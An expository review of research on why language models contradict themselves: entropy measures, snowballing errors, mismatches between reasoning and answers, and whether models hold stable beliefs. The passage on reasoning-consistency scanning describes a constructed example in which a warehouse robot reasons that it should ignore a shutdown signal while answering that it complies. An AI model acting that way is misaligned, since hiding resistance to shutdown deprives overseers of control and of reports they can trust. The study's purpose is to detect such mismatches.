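Li and colleagues measured how uncertain two Qwen models were as they wrote their stories. For each token they calculated the entropy, which is low when one continuation has nearly all the probability and high when many continuations share it. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_K$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

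Suppose the story has given Dorian blue eyes and the model is about to mention their colour again. If "blue" and "green" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If "blue" has 0.9 and "green" 0.1, it is

$$-(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47$$

Software that draws at random will still pick "green" one time in ten.

The table compares the average entropy per token in whole stories with the average in passages that the automated checker had marked as errors.

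| Model | Whole text | Passages with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.07 bits | 1.28 bits | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.14 bits | 1.28 bits | +12% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model "does not err unknowingly" doesn't follow, because entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, regardless of which option fits the story. If the probabilities in the example were reversed, with 0.1 for "blue" and 0.9 for "green", the entropy would still be 0.47 bits, but the model would contradict itself nine times out of ten. Entropy can also be high when nothing is in doubt, for example when "began" and "started" would do equally well.

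Another problem is the comparison with whole stories, because a passage has to contain a detail to contradict an earlier one, and names, numbers and descriptions are harder to predict than stock phrases even when they are correct. In a 25-token passage by the smaller model, the extra entropy adds up to about 5.2 bits. The researchers counted only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so a single word can contribute at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits. Other words in the passage must therefore have been less predictable too, which fits this explanation. A fairer baseline would be passages that contain the same kinds of detail without contradictions.

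High entropy may also fade before the errors stop. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked entropy in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model writes the same claim several times, was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. The study examined factual errors rather than self-contradictions, but if contradictions behave similarly, a warning system based on entropy would work best on the first mistake and miss many of those that follow.

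### Commitment to an early mistake

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of how one error leads to another, though the models it tested are obsolete. The researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through steps. A third were about whether a number was prime, and the rest were about whether a senator with a certain background had ever existed or whether a list of flights connected two cities.

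ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time, before showing any working. The answers were often wrong, and the models then gave false reasons for them. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it wasn't. ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own false claims in this way, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent.

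Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. They argue that once "No" is in the text, the most natural continuation is a factorisation, and since 9677 is prime, any factorisation the model writes will be false. On this view, the error did not come from a gap in the model's knowledge of factors.

The 87 percent is less impressive than it sounds because every claim in the follow-up test was false, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100 percent. There is also reason to suspect a bias, since GPT-4 evidently leaned heavily towards one answer in the first round. It answered only 16.6 percent of the original questions correctly, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the correct answer was the same for every question within a set.

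Snowballing also isn't a contradiction within a text. "9677 is not prime" and "13 × 745 = 9677" are consistent, and the conflict appears only when someone asks the model about the factor separately. If anything, a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written prevents such contradictions, because it adds a second falsehood that fits the first. If the model had worked out the factors correctly after writing "No", it would have contradicted itself, which would have warned the reader.

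Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering and removed most of the errors. The models answered all the senator questions correctly, and error rates fell to 10 percent or less for primes and 30 percent or less for flights. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95 percent of the time.

Newer models routinely reason before they answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects models from their own earlier mistakes. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They scored each new step against the total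 before it, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next step wrong.

Models without extended reasoning were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when the history contained no mistakes, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more mistakes into the history, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned at length before each answer were unaffected by the earlier mistakes.

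The mechanism here must differ somewhat from the one in the prime number questions. A false factorisation supports the wrong answer before it, but a wrong total doesn't require another error, because the model can add correctly to any number. Sinha and colleagues suggest a more general cause: models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

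Long reasoning seems to help less when the bad material is in the reasoning itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested this by inserting irrelevant passages into models' reasoning. When asked, the larger models identified such passages as unhelpful almost perfectly, but they struggled to recover when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning. With short insertions, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest. Like GPT-4 with the factor 13, these models could judge text correctly when asked about it but still make errors when continuing from it.

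Models also tend to repeat mistakes made earlier in a conversation. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75 percent of their wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes. With four options, a wrong guess would match a single earlier mistake a third of the time by chance. Entropy fell after the models had seen an answer, even a wrong one, which is another reason not to treat low entropy as a sign that a statement is right.

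Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims also cluster in ordinary factual writing. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in both cases, although the paper presents its higher ratio as evidence that bigger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the larger one. Multiplying these by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 0.80 to 0.50.

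Clustering of errors doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing, making them less likely to choose tokens on which they disagreed unusually widely with a stronger model. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35 to 74 percent, which is good evidence that a few word choices can affect much of what follows. Some of the improvement may still come from the stronger model's knowledge, although Chakrabarti kept the average disagreement between the two models constant to guard against this.

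### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Reasoning can prevent errors only if the answer follows from it. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) checked whether it does by removing the final answer from a model's written reasoning and asking readers which answer the rest supported. Readers could also mark the reasoning as inconclusive. The questions were multiple-choice, mostly about history and politics, in six languages.

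The researchers collected 72 annotations, with two annotators for each part of the sample. The annotators chose the same answer 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. They agreed less about whether the reasoning contained enough information (0.53) and least about whether it was coherent (0.39). Readers can apparently identify the answer an argument leads to more reliably than they can judge whether the argument is coherent.

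A Llama model then did the same for about 66,000 answers. The table gives the share of answers that differed from the one the judge marked as supported by the reasoning.

| Model | English | Korean | English, wrong answers only | Korean, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, long reasoning | 0.9% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.2% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% | 11.7% | 10.6% | 22.3% |
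| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 12.9% | 28.1% |

Mismatches were much more common when the answer was wrong, and long reasoning made them rarer, at least in English. Both patterns are plausible, but the rates are doubtful because the judge made many mistakes. It chose the same answer as the annotators on only 15 of the 24 items where the two annotators agreed. An error rate that high could produce all the mismatches in the table, although some of the nine disagreements may have been over whether the reasoning was conclusive.

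One of the paper's own examples shows how this happens. A model explains why Africa matches option D, which describes it as the poorest region with steady economic growth, and rejects option A, which says that Africa has the lowest growth. The judge's explanation also mentions Africa's significant growth, but the judge then says the reasoning supports A. This would be counted as a mismatch by the model, even though the model's reasoning led to D and it answered D.

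Another difficulty with the Korean figures is that the judge read English translations. The researchers had a native speaker check 30 translations from Spanish, two of which contained errors, but they don't describe a similar check for Korean.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) sorts mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer into six types. To create examples of each type, Santano edited the reasoning or the answer in transcripts from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one example, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and then answers that it accepts the command. A program based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to classify the examples.

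| Type | Problem | Examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | the text doesn't engage with the question | 4 | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | the reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions | 5 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | the reasoning leads nowhere | 4 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | the answer goes against the conclusion | 7 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | the answer ignores points the reasoning raised | 7 | 0.62 |
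| Perfunctory reasoning | the reasoning is too thin to produce the answer | 5 | 0.83 |

(A recall of 0.75 is impossible with seven examples. Santano also made five borderline cases, and the recall figures probably include some of them.)

Of the problem types, only contradictory reasoning and reasoning reversal are self-contradictions. The program correctly labelled none of the five examples of contradictory reasoning, though it may have flagged some of them as another type. Santano planted the problems, so the labels show what each edit was meant to do, and there is no figure for how often independent readers would agree with them.

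When Santano ran the program on unedited transcripts from three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, it flagged between 0 and 26 percent of them, depending on the model and the test. Most of the flags were for absent or perfunctory reasoning, so these are not rates of self-contradiction. The 26 percent came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows only a summary of its reasoning. A summary may well look too thin to support the answer even if the full reasoning supports it.

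Gemini also produced an example of reversal. It was given part of a software build file and had to choose which stage of its own development the text came from. Its summary first favoured pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, but then stated that a question of this kind probably came from a test for language models. Gemini answered pretraining, and the program reported a contradiction. But the file could have come from pretraining data even if the question about it came from a test.

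These methods compare only written text. A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is evidence that the written reasoning didn't determine the answer or left something out. A match is weaker evidence that the reasoning did determine the answer, because a model can write reasoning that fits an answer it would have given anyway.

### Corrections in long reasoning

Reasoning often contains statements that are later openly corrected. As in a conversation, these aren't self-contradictions, because the correction replaces the earlier statement. Ovalle and colleagues make the same distinction. Their example of a logical contradiction is reasoning in which option B is correct and later option C is, "without reconciling the contradiction". Santano likewise doesn't count a model as inconsistent when it explores several directions before settling on one.

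Whether annotators count self-corrections as contradictions has a large effect on comparisons between models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21 to 55 percent of responses from models trained for long reasoning, compared with 3 to 15 percent for similar models without that training. An annotator who marked every withdrawn statement as a contradiction would conclude that reasoning models contradict themselves several times as often, even though many of those marks would be for mistakes the models had corrected.

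Readers can find a model's corrections hard to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a piece of reasoning that contained errors. Many found it too long, repetitive and badly organised. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the reasoning branched or went back to revise earlier steps. One said that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier".

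To test an error-finding tool, the researchers had annotators label 2,030 sentences in 13 pieces of reasoning. Of these sentences, 1,171 made a checkable claim. Annotators settled disagreements by discussion. They marked errors even if the model corrected them later, which makes sense when the aim is to find where the reasoning went wrong, but a count of these marks would overstate how many errors remain at the end. The tool found 80 percent of the marked errors, but only 31 percent of its flags were correct.

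Sixteen people then used the tool to diagnose reasoning errors. A mathematics student traced a wrong answer through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model had not reduced a digit after borrowing from it. Whenever this mistake later produced an impossible digit of 10, the model went back and adjusted other digits without correcting the original error.

Another participant examined a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model first qualified a statistic with "but I'm not sure", then used the same figure as an established fact in later steps, without any new evidence. An annotator looking for contradictions would probably not flag this, because the figure stayed the same while the model's stated confidence in it rose.

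### Do models have beliefs to contradict?

When a person says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and later says 1899, we usually assume that they believe one date and gave the other by mistake, or that they changed their mind. Researchers disagree about whether anything similar applies to a language model.

The case against stable beliefs is that models often lack the consistency that a belief normally produces. Someone who believes that the tower opened in 1889 will give that date however the question is put, and will use it when planning an anniversary. By contrast, Mündler and colleagues got ChatGPT to change details of its own sentences by asking for them in a different form, with no new evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated views shifted a lot after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more prone to gradual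 shifts as it read and did research. The models' stated beliefs and their behavior also changed separately. On this view, a model tends to write one date after some texts and another date after others, and no further fact determines which date it really believes.

This evidence isn't decisive. People also change their views under persuasion, which suggests they had views to change, and their actions often lag behind their opinions. The changes in ChatGPT's details are harder to explain this way, because the second request contained no reason to revise a date.

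People who think models have stable beliefs, or something close to them, can explain contradictions in at least three ways. One is random choice. Suppose a model consistently gives the answer 1889 a probability of 0.6 and 1899 a probability of 0.4. Two independent answers will conflict almost half the time, even though the model hasn't changed. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) offers some support. Across 18 models, the correct answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16 to 47 percent of the cases where a model answered incorrectly. But random choice can't explain most of ChatGPT's resampled contradictions, since the rate barely fell when Mündler and colleagues turned the randomness off.

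Another explanation is that the model has the right information but fails to retrieve it. The best evidence for this is GPT-4's answers about factors and the models that identified unhelpful passages but couldn't recover from them. The explanation also fits contradictions between distant parts of a story, although conflicting statements are no farther apart than expected by chance. It fits ChatGPT's resampled contradictions less well, because annotators found no support for either version in 63.1 percent of them, and a model that had the right answer should have given it at least once.

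The remaining explanation is that a model gives different answers in different contexts, though each answer may be stable in its own context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on two models. For each of 30 cases, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, and after each piece they asked it several times for the probability of an event. About half the variation in the answers to a case was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model could therefore answer fairly consistently after one piece of reasoning and give a different answer after another.

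Smolin and Wilder also designed the most direct test of whether a model's answers are consistent with a single belief. They used 500 cases of each of three problems: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For every case, they asked the model 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

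They then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability of a yes is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$ and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The other two numbers allow for a question that makes the model more cautious or its answers noisier. If the model has no coherent view of a case, no value of $z$ will fit all its answers.

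The researchers estimated $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models' decisions also depended more on how a choice was presented, and they often required more certainty to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Such a model could contradict itself by giving an event a 60 percent chance and refusing a bet worth taking at that probability, yet still rank the cases coherently by being more willing to bet on events it rated as more likely.

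These results are compatible with the view that models have no beliefs. Every question about a patient includes the same medical details, so a model that merely reacted to those details in the same way each time would also give consistent answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that their test measures whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behaviour, and doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs in a fuller sense. Consistency alone also isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs. GPT-2 Small seldom contradicted itself in the news study, probably because it seldom made a clear claim.

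Stability may also be a matter of degree. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as the share of the other statements $x$ the model doesn't reject for which $P$ stays above the threshold for belief once $x$ is assumed:

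$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

These probabilities came from a small program trained to read each model's internal activity and classify statements as true, false or neither. Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. The strength of a belief predicted less than half of the variation in its stability.

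The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, so the measure predicts behaviour to some extent. However, models tended to be unusually stable or unstable about the same statements. That could reflect how their beliefs are connected, or just that some statements are harder to classify, and Dies and colleagues say their analysis can't tell which explanation is right.

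Researchers could compare the explanations by taking a fact on which a model has contradicted itself and asking about it again under different conditions, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Random choice | The same prompt produces both answers in steady proportions, and only one when the randomness is off |
| Failed retrieval | A direct question or a reminder brings out the right answer, even with the randomness off |
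| Different contexts | Each context favours one answer, and researchers can predict which |
| No stable belief | Trivial changes in wording alter the answer in no predictable way |

The last two are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the answer depends on how someone asks. They differ in whether a pattern found in some questions carries over to new ones. Smolin and Wilder tested this by predicting answers to a type of question they had left out of the analysis, and found that the pattern carried over for the most capable models. Their prompts supplied the relevant information, though, so the result may not hold when a model has to recall a birth date or match an eye colour it mentioned 3,000 words earlier.

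To test contradictions directly, researchers could start with a text in which a model gives two opening dates for the Eiffel Tower. They would then ask the model how old the tower was in 1900, whether it was standing in 1895 and which anniversary it had in 1939, putting each question in several wordings and always in a new conversation. If nearly all the replies fit 1889, the other date was probably a slip. If the replies split between the two dates and nothing about the questions predicts which one the model will use, there seems to be no basis for saying that it believes one date rather than the other.
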